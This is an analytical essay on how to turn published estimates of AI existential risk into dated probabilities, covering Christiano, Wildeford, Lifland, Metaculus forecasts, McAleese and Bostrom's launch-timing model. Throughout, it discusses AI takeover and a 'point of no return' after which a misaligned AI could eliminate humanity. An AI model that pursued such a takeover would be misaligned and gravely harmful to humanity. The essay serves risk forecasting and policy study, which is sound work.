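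In 2023 Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, published his guesses about the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Cause | Most humans die | Irreversibly bad future |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 22% |
| Other deaths, such as from a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 9% |
| Other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia | None | 15% |
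| Total | 20% | 46% |

Grey and Segerie's list puts the 46% beside Christiano's name without a time horizon. The figure is more than twice as high as either his estimate that most people die or his estimate of an AI takeover. The rest of the 46% comes from war, terrorism and bad decisions during very fast change. If AI sped up technology and something else then killed everyone, Christiano would not call those deaths "from AI", so an analyst has to decide whether an AI catastrophe includes them.

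Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others. The ten-year limit is also approximate, because his takeover figure includes takeovers before human labour is obsolete and does not separate out those more than ten years afterwards, though he thought nearly all the risk fell within that time. He also did not say whether the 46% already allows for the chance that nobody ever builds such AI. If it does, and he put that chance at 10%, his risk given arrival would be 51%.

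### Why a lag lowers the risk by an early date

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2050 and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over the ten years after it arrives. The chance that it arrives by 2040 is 50%. If it does, an average of five of those ten years will have passed by 2040, so the chance of catastrophe by then is 50% × 20% × ½, or 5%. Multiplying only 50% by 20% gives 10%, which includes catastrophes that would happen after 2040.

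| Deadline | AGI by then | Simple product | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2040 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 2050 | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| 2060 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The simple product overstates the risk near the deadline but is nearly right once the window is much longer than the lag. An analyst who divided the correct 5% for 2040 by the 50% chance of arrival would conclude that AGI carries a 10% risk, half the true 20%.

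If the conditional risk and the lag don't depend on the arrival date, the general rule is

**Calendar estimate for T = r × the average of F(T − lag)**

where the average is over all the possible lags. Often it is enough to move the deadline back by the average lag and then use the simple product. In the example the average lag is five years, and 20% of the 25% chance of arrival by 2035 gives the correct 5% for 2040. The shortcut is exact only where the chance of arrival rises in a straight line. For 2035 it gives zero instead of 1.25%, because it ignores catastrophes that come sooner than average.

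Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that he saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040. He thought AI would reach that point within weeks or months of being able to do literally all human cognitive work, or within a couple of years on a looser standard. These dates are therefore close to those for what he calls powerful AI, though perhaps slightly late.

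By 2040, AI that arrived before 2030 will have had its full ten years. The risk of an irreversibly bad future by 2040 therefore lies between 15% × 46%, or 7%, and 40% × 46%, or 18%. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years and the chance of arrival rises in a straight line, the risk by 2040 is 13%. Christiano called his dates old guesses. Later in the interview he noticed that his separate views on AI capabilities and engineering obstacles implied about a 60% chance of arrival by 2040, and he didn't know which number he would endorse. Using 60% instead of 40% raises the 13% to 17%.

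### Wildeford's hundred years

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and then co-chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave both kinds of estimate in 2023. He found "AGI" too vague, so he used the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire's term "minimal menace" for AI that can cause an existential catastrophe autonomously. He estimated a 28% chance that, if such AI existed by the end of 2070, an existential catastrophe attributable to it would follow within 100 years.

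He also forecast the state of the world at the end of 2100:

| World in 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today's, without explosive growth or existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| A rogue AI has killed everyone | 1% |
| A dictatorship that people set up by misusing AI | 4% |
| Extinction from any other cause | 2% |
| Good for humans, but with another moral disaster, such as abuse of digital minds | 6% |
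| A very good future with aligned AI | 5% |

The two outcomes with a rogue AI add up to 10%. A 36% chance of minimal menace AI by 2070 (10% divided by 28%) would reconcile the two forecasts if every catastrophe came by 2100. But Wildeford gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2054 and an 80% chance before 2400, so his probability for 2070 must be between 50% and 80%. Even at 50%, multiplying by 28% gives 14%, four points more than his forecast for 2100.

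The lag could account for those four points. If the AI arrives in 2060, a hundred-year clock runs until 2160, and the forecasts agree if about 29% of the risk falls after 2100. Wildeford's other numbers are consistent with that. They give a 50% chance of minimal menace AI before 2054 and a 73% chance of a familiar world in 2100, so there must be at least a 23% chance of both. If both happen, AI that could cause an existential catastrophe will have existed for more than 45 years without causing one or transforming the economy, and it may still be dangerous.

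A broader definition of catastrophe would work equally well. Adding the 4% for dictatorship brings the total for 2100 to 14%, and dividing that by 28% gives an arrival probability of 50%. Wildeford didn't say whether a dictatorship that people set up with AI would be attributable to the AI. Counting only extinction by a rogue AI would mean dividing 1% by 28%, which gives an arrival probability below 4%, far too low for Wildeford's stated timeline. Wildeford wasn't sure how seriously anyone should take forecasts more than 75 years ahead.

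### Which milestone starts the clock

"Within ten years of AGI" can also describe different periods, depending on which system counts as AGI. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) collects forecasts of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. Weak AGI is an easier milestone than the site's "first general AI system". In July 2025 the median forecast was 30 months. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability below 8 months and a quarter above ten years, including 12% above fifty years.

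Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe as soon as it arrives, and no earlier system is dangerous. The risk within ten years of superintelligence is then 20%, but the risk within ten years of weak AGI is 15%, because in a quarter of cases superintelligence arrives more than ten years after weak AGI. Within 30 months of weak AGI, the risk is 10%.

These forecasts change quickly. The question's median on Metaculus fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 29 months a year later. The upper quartile fell only from 142 months in November 2024 to 135 in late October 2025, so the change matters more for a deadline two years after the AI arrives than for one ten years after.

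Adding the median gap to a median arrival date can produce a contradiction. In late October 2025, the page for casens's question showed a median of September 2027 for weak AGI and a gap of 33 months, which would put superintelligence in mid-2030. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave June 2033 as the median date for the first general AI system, which should not come after superintelligence. Different people answer each question, and medians can't simply be added. Because these delays are so lopsided, the median date for superintelligence is probably later than the sum.

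*Quick Polls on AI Timelines* illustrates the problem on a smaller scale. The respondents' median dates put the start of "crazy" change about a year after AGI, but the gap was about three years when each person's two answers were compared. The poll's author expected the change to start six years before AGI, partly because of modelling that pointed to 10% world economic growth before 2029. An estimate that starts counting at AGI would leave out any catastrophe caused by such early upheaval. Any such catastrophe would belong in N(T).

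Most of this does not matter for an estimate with no deadline. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* considers a long gap between AGI and superintelligence plausible but says it affects only how soon doom would come, not how likely it is. That is consistent for an undated estimate, as long as people do not use the extra time to make AI safer.

### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the conditional risk near 100% in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For a reader who accepts this and expects a short lag between superintelligence and extinction, the probability of extinction by 2050 is nearly the probability that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050.

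The book's central sentence is narrower than its title. As quoted by Lawfare, it refers to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like the present understanding of AI. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares stated the same conditions and added "anytime soon". Yudkowsky had similarly written in TIME in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like the current circumstances is that everyone dies. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz adds the missing conditions to the title and would put "probably" before "dies".

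Because these conditions are part of the arrival event, F(T) must be the probability that somebody builds superintelligence *in this way* by the deadline, which is lower than the probability that somebody builds it at all. Superintelligence built after a long delay, with much better methods, needs its own conditional risk.

BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they would "be surprised if it were still more than 20 years away". The quote gives no probability, but if "surprised" means a chance below 20%, the implied risk for the mid-2040s is above 80%. This figure assumes current methods and no deliberate halt, although Yudkowsky and Soares are calling for one. A reader who starts at 80% and sees a 25% chance of a halt that lasts through the period would lower the figure to 60%. The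 conditional risk stays the same, because the halt affects only whether anyone builds the AI by then.

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces five of Yudkowsky's objections to "p(doom)". The first also concerns human choices, as he wants the probability of doom given some course of action. He adds that people with the same number can have very different models of the world, that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them, that most people have little training in stating probabilities, and that people use the figure socially like a star sign.

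The post's author suggests separating an overall p(doom) from the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". The second figure depends on how hard the problem is, while the first also depends on how well humanity handles it. One commenter replied that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so the second figure could drastically overstate the risk. The commenter also expected people to quote that figure as a forecast for the current path.

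The two kinds of figure fit together if q is the probability that superintelligence, when it comes, comes soon and by present methods:

**r = q × risk with present methods + (1 − q) × risk with later methods**

If the risk is 95% with present methods and 30% with later ones, and q is 20%, the overall risk given superintelligence is 43%. Someone who quoted the 95% as a forecast would be stating more than twice the overall risk. The commenter is right to object to that use, but the split still shows where two people disagree.

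How much effort people make to prevent a takeover can matter just as much. Christiano put the chance that AI built by humans takes over at 15% with realistic efforts and about 50% with none, though he thought "no effort" was too unclear to be a fully coherent condition.

### Alexander's timeline and risk

*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, June 11, 2026) gives the arrival dates, the lag and the risk. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He notes in a footnote that he is assuming no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

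His risk estimate starts from a later milestone, the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He sees a 25% chance of reaching that point within three years of AGI, 50% within ten years and 75% within fifty years. At the present level of corporate safety work, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross that point will want to eliminate humanity. With only the safety work that normal corporate incentives encourage, he would put that chance at 50%.

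The table compares the simple product with a calculation that includes the gap. The calculation places the first 25% of the probability of AGI in 2027, because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, and interpolates linearly between his other dates. It assumes that the gap has the same distribution whenever AGI arrives. Alexander gives no figures beyond his last quartiles, so the results for 2100 are ranges.

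| Deadline | AGI by then | 20% of it | Point of no return by then | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 36% | 7.1% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 2040 | 64% | 12.7% | 27% | 5.5% |
| 2100 | 75–100% | 15–20% | 56–100% | 11–20% |

The simple product is nearly five times too high for 2030 and more than twice too high for 2040, but for 2100 the two ranges largely overlap. The deaths could come later than any of these dates, since an AI that can no longer be stopped might not kill people right away.

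The 2030 figure also depends heavily on treating the gap as independent of the arrival date. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could bring AGI sooner and also shorten the time to superintelligence. If early arrivals tend to have short gaps, the risk by 2030 is higher than 1.5%. His most likely scenario is faster than the table might suggest, with AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s. It doesn't include the very long delays to which he gives some probability.

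A wider definition of catastrophe more than doubles the risk. If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees an "additional 30%" chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential because the AIs are partly misaligned, they serve an abhorrent regime, or a disaster happens on the way. Taken as 30% of the remaining 80%, this adds 24 points, for a total of 44%. The converted figures become about 3% for 2030, 12% for 2040 and 25% to 44% for 2100. They are less certain than the narrower ones because one of his examples is a nuclear war, which the timelines assume won't happen. A war or an engineered pandemic could also come before the point of no return.

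Alexander's 20% and 44% are close to Christiano's 22% and 46%, but Christiano's figures mostly cover the first ten years. Alexander gives a 50% chance that the point of no return comes within ten years of AGI, so his figures for that period are about 10% and 22%. Part of the difference arises because Alexander counts from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work, which probably arrives before Christiano's starting point, AI that makes all human labour obsolete.

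The dates may already need revision. Alexander said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, but Lifland has since shortened his timeline.

A pause would change the calendar figures much more than Alexander's own p(doom). He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years. He still puts his p(doom) at about 20%, partly because he expects a pause mostly to delay the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower that figure. Delay does lower calendar estimates. If every such pause began soon enough and lasted past 2040, the 5.5% estimate for 2040 would fall to 3.3%. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because he thinks a pause is more likely if AI was going to arrive late anyway.

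A long pause would also leave more time for competing risks. For a thirty-year pause, Alexander gives humanity a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through gradual social decline. If these risks are independent, the chance that humanity destroys itself in at least one of these ways before the AI arrives is about 14%.

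## When the risk depends on the arrival date

Alexander used the same 20% whether the point of no return comes in 2030 or 2090, and most published estimates also have one conditional risk for every arrival year. In September 2022 Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report and helped found Samotsvety, asked people for a separate risk for each period in which AGI might arrive. He wrote in *Forecasting thread* (2022) that he knew of no earlier survey on how the risk varies with timelines. His own answers were:

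| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.45% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.85% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.45% |

Lifland started from an overall guess of about 50%, so the total of 50.45% shows that his answers are consistent but adds no new evidence. The arrival probabilities sum to 100%, so they assign no probability to AGI never being built. If 10 of the 38 percentage points assigned to arrival after 2060 went to that possibility instead, the total would drop to about 46%.

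AGI that arrives by 2030 contributes 5.5 percentage points of the risk, AGI that arrives by 2040 contributes 20.9, and AGI that arrives by 2060 contributes 33.4. Like the 5.8% converted from Beckstead's estimate, these figures include catastrophes at any time after AGI arrives, possibly long after. When a reader asked Lifland whether he thought any misaligned AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, he said he wasn't confident that the first one would be capable of it, but he thought humanity would very likely have to solve alignment at some point. The thread also didn't define AGI, and one participant asked what Lifland meant by it.

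Lifland's risk estimate falls by 20 points from the earliest period to the latest, much less than most other participants' estimates. Of the 34 people who answered for both periods, 32 gave the earlier one a higher risk, and the median drop was 49 points. Kokotajlo went from 95% for AGI before 2025 to 50% for AGI after 2060. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, gave much lower estimates, but hers also fell, from 12% for AGI in 2025–2030 to 4% for AGI after 2060. The participants were volunteers on forums where many people worry about AI, so their agreement that later arrival means lower risk is more informative than the level of their estimates.

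### The Metaculus version

In October 2022, Kokotajlo wrote in the thread that its question was now on Metaculus. A copy of the Metaculus page from November 2025 shows 50% if AGI arrives by the end of 2024, 50% if it arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for 2030–2039, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099.

It is unclear whether these are the community's forecasts. They appear in a column headed "My Prediction", and the page doesn't show the number of forecasters. The 28%, 16% and 15% look like somebody's judgement, because an empty form probably wouldn't start with such uneven values. The two 50% figures could be the form's defaults. The calculations below treat all five numbers as forecasts, but any result that relies on the 50% for 2025–2029 is less reliable.

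The question resolves in January 2125. If only catastrophes before then count, AGI that arrives in 2030 has 95 years to cause one, and AGI that arrives in 2099 has 25. The deadline could therefore explain some of the decline from 28% to 15%, although 25 years is longer than the lag most of the worried forecasters expect between AGI and catastrophe. If a period passes without AGI, the forecast for that period can't turn out right or wrong, because its condition was never met. This has already happened to the forecast for the earliest period, on the usual assumption that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2024.

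### One average for very different risks

The table combines the Metaculus risks first with Lifland's arrival probabilities, and then with an invented faster timeline closer to the more aggressive forecasts of 2026. It applies the 15% risk to all arrivals after 2060.

| AGI arrives | Risk on Metaculus | Lifland's timeline | Faster timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 50% | 8% | 30% |
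| 2030–2040 | 28% | 28% | 40% |
| 2040–2060 | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| After 2060 | 15% | 38% | 10% |
| **Overall risk** | | **22%** | **31%** |

AGI is certain to arrive in both timelines, and both use the same risk for each arrival period. The overall risk is still nine percentage points higher in the faster timeline, because AGI is more likely to arrive in the early years, when the risk is higher. With Lifland's own risk estimates, which hardly depend on the arrival date, the same change of timeline raises the overall risk by only four points, from 50.5% to 54.5%.

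If every arrival comes before 2100, F(2100) is 100%, and dividing the 22% by it gives 22%. That average is less than half the 50% risk if AGI arrives before 2030. On Lifland's timeline, the average risk is 33% for arrivals before 2040 and 15% for later ones. A government preparing for AGI in 2030 would badly underestimate the risk if it relied on the 22%.

The average alone is compatible with any risk from zero to 100% for arrivals before 2030. Those arrivals have a 9% probability in Lifland's timeline. If all of them ended in catastrophe, they would account for nine of the 22 points of average risk, and later arrivals could account for the other 13. If none did, later arrivals could account for all 22.

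If the risk depends on the arrival date, years without AGI also change the probability of catastrophe given AGI, which wouldn't happen if the conditional risk were constant. With the Metaculus risks and the faster timeline, reaching 2030 without AGI would lower that probability from 31% to 23%, because only the later, safer arrival dates would remain. On Lifland's timeline, it would fall from 22% to 19%.

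### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has a 20% chance and enters a probability q. A common scoring rule imposes a penalty of (1 − q)² if extinction happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q², which is smallest when q is 20%, so the forecaster does best by entering what they believe. But if extinction prevents scoring, only the q² penalty can ever be applied, and the forecaster does best by entering zero whatever they believe.

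This gives people who care about their scores a reason to enter numbers that are too low. The incentive is probably weak for the arrival-date question, because few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2125 to see a score. Anyone who exaggerates the risk as a warning will also escape a penalty. The Metaculus values therefore depend mostly on the forecasters' sincerity, and the site's good record on short-range questions is little evidence that those values are accurate.

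The incentive should matter more when the resolution date is near. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), on the same site, has a resolution date of January 2036. In October 2025 the forecast from 142 people was 2%. That can't be compared directly with the 28% or 50%, because it covers only extinction within five years of AGI, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from forecasters protecting their scores. If forecasters lower their answers more for early dates, when they might live to receive their scores, the real risk would fall more steeply from early to late arrivals than the forecasts suggest.

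### What early arrival would indicate, and what delay would change

"If AGI comes early, the risk is 50%" can be a statement about what an early arrival would be evidence of. AGI in 2027 would suggest that existing methods were almost sufficient and that capabilities were improving very fast. An AI might then be able to take over soon after it arrived, before people understood it. The conditional risk r(a) includes everything that the arrival date would indicate.

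The same sentence can also be a causal claim that speeding up AGI would raise the risk and slowing it down would lower it. Policymakers need to know whether this is true, but they can't learn it from r(a). Suppose that in one possible world, current methods lead to AGI in 2030 with a 50% risk, and ten more years of safety work would lower the risk to 45%. In another, AGI needs new ideas and arrives in 2040 with a 28% risk. A forecaster who doesn't know which world is real would correctly put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives in 2030 and 28% if it arrives in 2040. But a government that delayed AGI from 2030 to 2040 would lower the risk by five points, not 22, because it would still be in the world where current methods are enough to build AGI.

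Lifland's explanation of his numbers contains both kinds of reasoning. He divided the half of the futures in which humanity succeeds into three groups:

- In 10% of all futures, alignment turns out not to be very hard and common-sense precautions are enough. Timelines matter little here, though short ones might hurt slightly.
- In 20%, researchers solve alignment mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. He thought the arrival date mattered most in these futures, because a later one leaves more time for research and for the field to grow.
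- In another 20%, technical work succeeds with strong support from governance and coordination, which slow development down and give researchers time with systems that are useful to study but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

He was unsure how much a later date would help even the middle group, since under some assumptions longer timelines leave researchers *less* time with powerful systems. For the group that relies on coordination, he was unsure whether delay would help or hurt, because the leading developers might by then be people with no concern for alignment, which would make cooperation harder. He slightly favoured longer timelines because they probably come with more warning shots, smaller AI accidents that alert people to the danger. This reason is largely evidential, because slow progress may produce more warnings while a pause that stopped companies from deploying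 AI could produce fewer.

### McAleese's one point a year

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* is about the causal effect of the arrival date on the risk. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the figure might be 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. He estimated that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

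In the notation used for the conversions, r(a) is 50% minus one percentage point for each year after 2022, which gives 42% for arrival in 2030, 32% for 2040 and 12% for 2060. If arrival is assumed to fall in the middle of each of Lifland's periods, his arrival probabilities give an average risk of 20% to 24%, close to the 22% from the Metaculus values. The agreement may be a coincidence, and McAleese described his inputs as very uncertain.

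He chose a straight line because he expected several influences to cancel out. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows later progress, but their numbers are growing, and their experiments become more relevant as AI gets closer to the systems that will matter. The straight line is hardest to believe near the end, because going from 2% to 1% means removing half the remaining risk, while going from 50% to 49% removes only a fiftieth of it. If the 50% risk instead fell each year by 2% of its current value, it would still drop by one point in the first year, but after fifty years it would be 18% instead of zero.

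McAleese compared the yearly gain with the risk from other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. Using Ord's figures, including 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change, he found that the steadily accumulating risks add up to about 0.003% a year. That is about 1/300 of the one percentage point gained from a year of alignment research. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much added risk.

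Ord gave higher estimates for new technologies other than AI. His figures for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen man-made dangers combine to about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, so on McAleese's numbers delay still reduces the total risk at first. If the AI risk falls by 2% of its value each year, the yearly gain from delay shrinks to 0.08 points when the AI risk reaches 4%, after about 125 years, and further delay no longer helps. However, the risk from other new technologies might not be spread evenly. If engineered pathogens became easy to make in the 2040s, an aligned superintelligence that arrived in 2039 might prevent a disaster that one arriving in 2050 would be too late to stop.

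Delay would also change the conditions under which people build superintelligence. A war or a breakdown in relations between major powers could make cooperation on AI much harder. Cheaper hardware would let more groups build dangerous systems, including some with no money for a safety team, and would intensify the race between them. But McAleese thought genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent people within several decades. He expected them to speed up alignment more than other AI research, because alignment depends more on foresight and less on trial and error. He preferred slowing down dangerous technologies in general while speeding up protective ones, which would gain time for alignment without leaving humanity exposed to the other dangerous technologies.

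### Bostrom's launch date

Nick Bostrom, who distinguished step risks from state risks, has since worked out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. An early launch is more likely to kill everyone, but people continue to die of age and disease during a delay, and he assumes that a successful launch would let doctors prevent most of those deaths.

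In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which corresponds to a yearly mortality hazard m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the hazard falls to m₁ = 1/1,400, about that of a healthy 20-year-old today. A launch now would give people an average of 1,400 more years if it succeeded and none if it failed. Compared with never launching, it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

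To work out the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If p₀ is the risk today, the risk at a launch t years from now is

**P(t) = p₀e^(−kt), where k = −ln(1 − g)**

and the delay that gives the highest life expectancy is

**t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. When safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the formulas give these results:

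| Risk today | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 18.6% |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 18.6% |

With a 50% risk today, an immediate launch would give an average of 700 more years of life. If everyone waited 9.4 years, about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch, but the lower risk would raise the average to about 910 years. Waiting longer would reduce the average, because ordinary deaths would take away more years than the added safety gained. The risk at which waiting stops helping doesn't depend on the starting risk, so every delayed launch in the table has the same 18.6% risk.

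In the table, immediate launches carry a risk of 1% or 5% and delayed ones carry 18.6%, even though waiting lowers the risk in all seven cases. The delayed launches are riskier because people waited only when the danger was high. An observer who had only the dates and the risks could wrongly infer that waiting raised the risk.

The best delay depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. For a 50% starting risk, it is 3.9 years if the work removes half the risk each year, because the danger soon becomes small. If the work removes only 1% a year, launching immediately is best under the formula, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Other assumptions matter less when the work removes 10% a year. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also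 twice as good, the delay shortens to 6.7 years, and adding moderate risk aversion raises it to 8.4.

Bostrom also separates the date when AGI becomes possible from the date when its developers fully deploy it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use its help. In one scenario, this work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months and 25% a year for the following year, which would take a 50% risk down to 26%. A risk estimate for "AGI in 2030" can therefore vary by about a factor of two depending on whether developers would deploy the system at once or wait until 2031. As a rough guide, Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI and pausing briefly before deployment.

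### Objections to the launch model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today, although his earlier work did much to make future generations central to the study of existential risk. Häggström suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then disown it as just the result of one set of assumptions. Bostrom acknowledged the restriction from the start. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, he wrote that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but had left it out for length. He later replied to comments on the paper that concern for existing people might be one part of a more plausible and more complex ethical view.

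The restriction greatly affects the answer. If the only aim is humanity's survival, ordinary mortality is no longer a reason not to wait, but the chance of some other existential catastrophe is. We can account for this by replacing the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's formula with Ord's 8% per century, assuming that a safe superintelligence would end those other dangers. For a 50% starting risk, the best delay then rises from 9 years to 39, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 0.8%. A person who cares about both existing people and humanity's survival would want a date in between.

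Häggström also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He expects that the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He thinks that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but argues that it has no clear overall effect, because wanting a safe future for one's children favours waiting, while wanting to save one's parents favours moving quickly.

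Another objection concerns a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic pointed out that the basic model would then justify giving 1,400 years to slightly more than 3% of people by killing everyone else now. The expected number of years is the same as in a gamble where everyone lives or dies together, but most people would find the certain killing much harder to accept.

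Bostrom cautions that the models assume somebody can choose the launch date. A real pause might come too early and use up people's willingness to pause again when it mattered. It could also push development into secret programmes or less careful countries, or let hardware and algorithms accumulate until AI advanced in a sudden jump. AGI that arrived in 2040 after such a pause could be more dangerous than AGI that arrived then because the research was difficult, so a forecaster's estimate of the risk from AGI arriving in 2040 might not apply after a pause.
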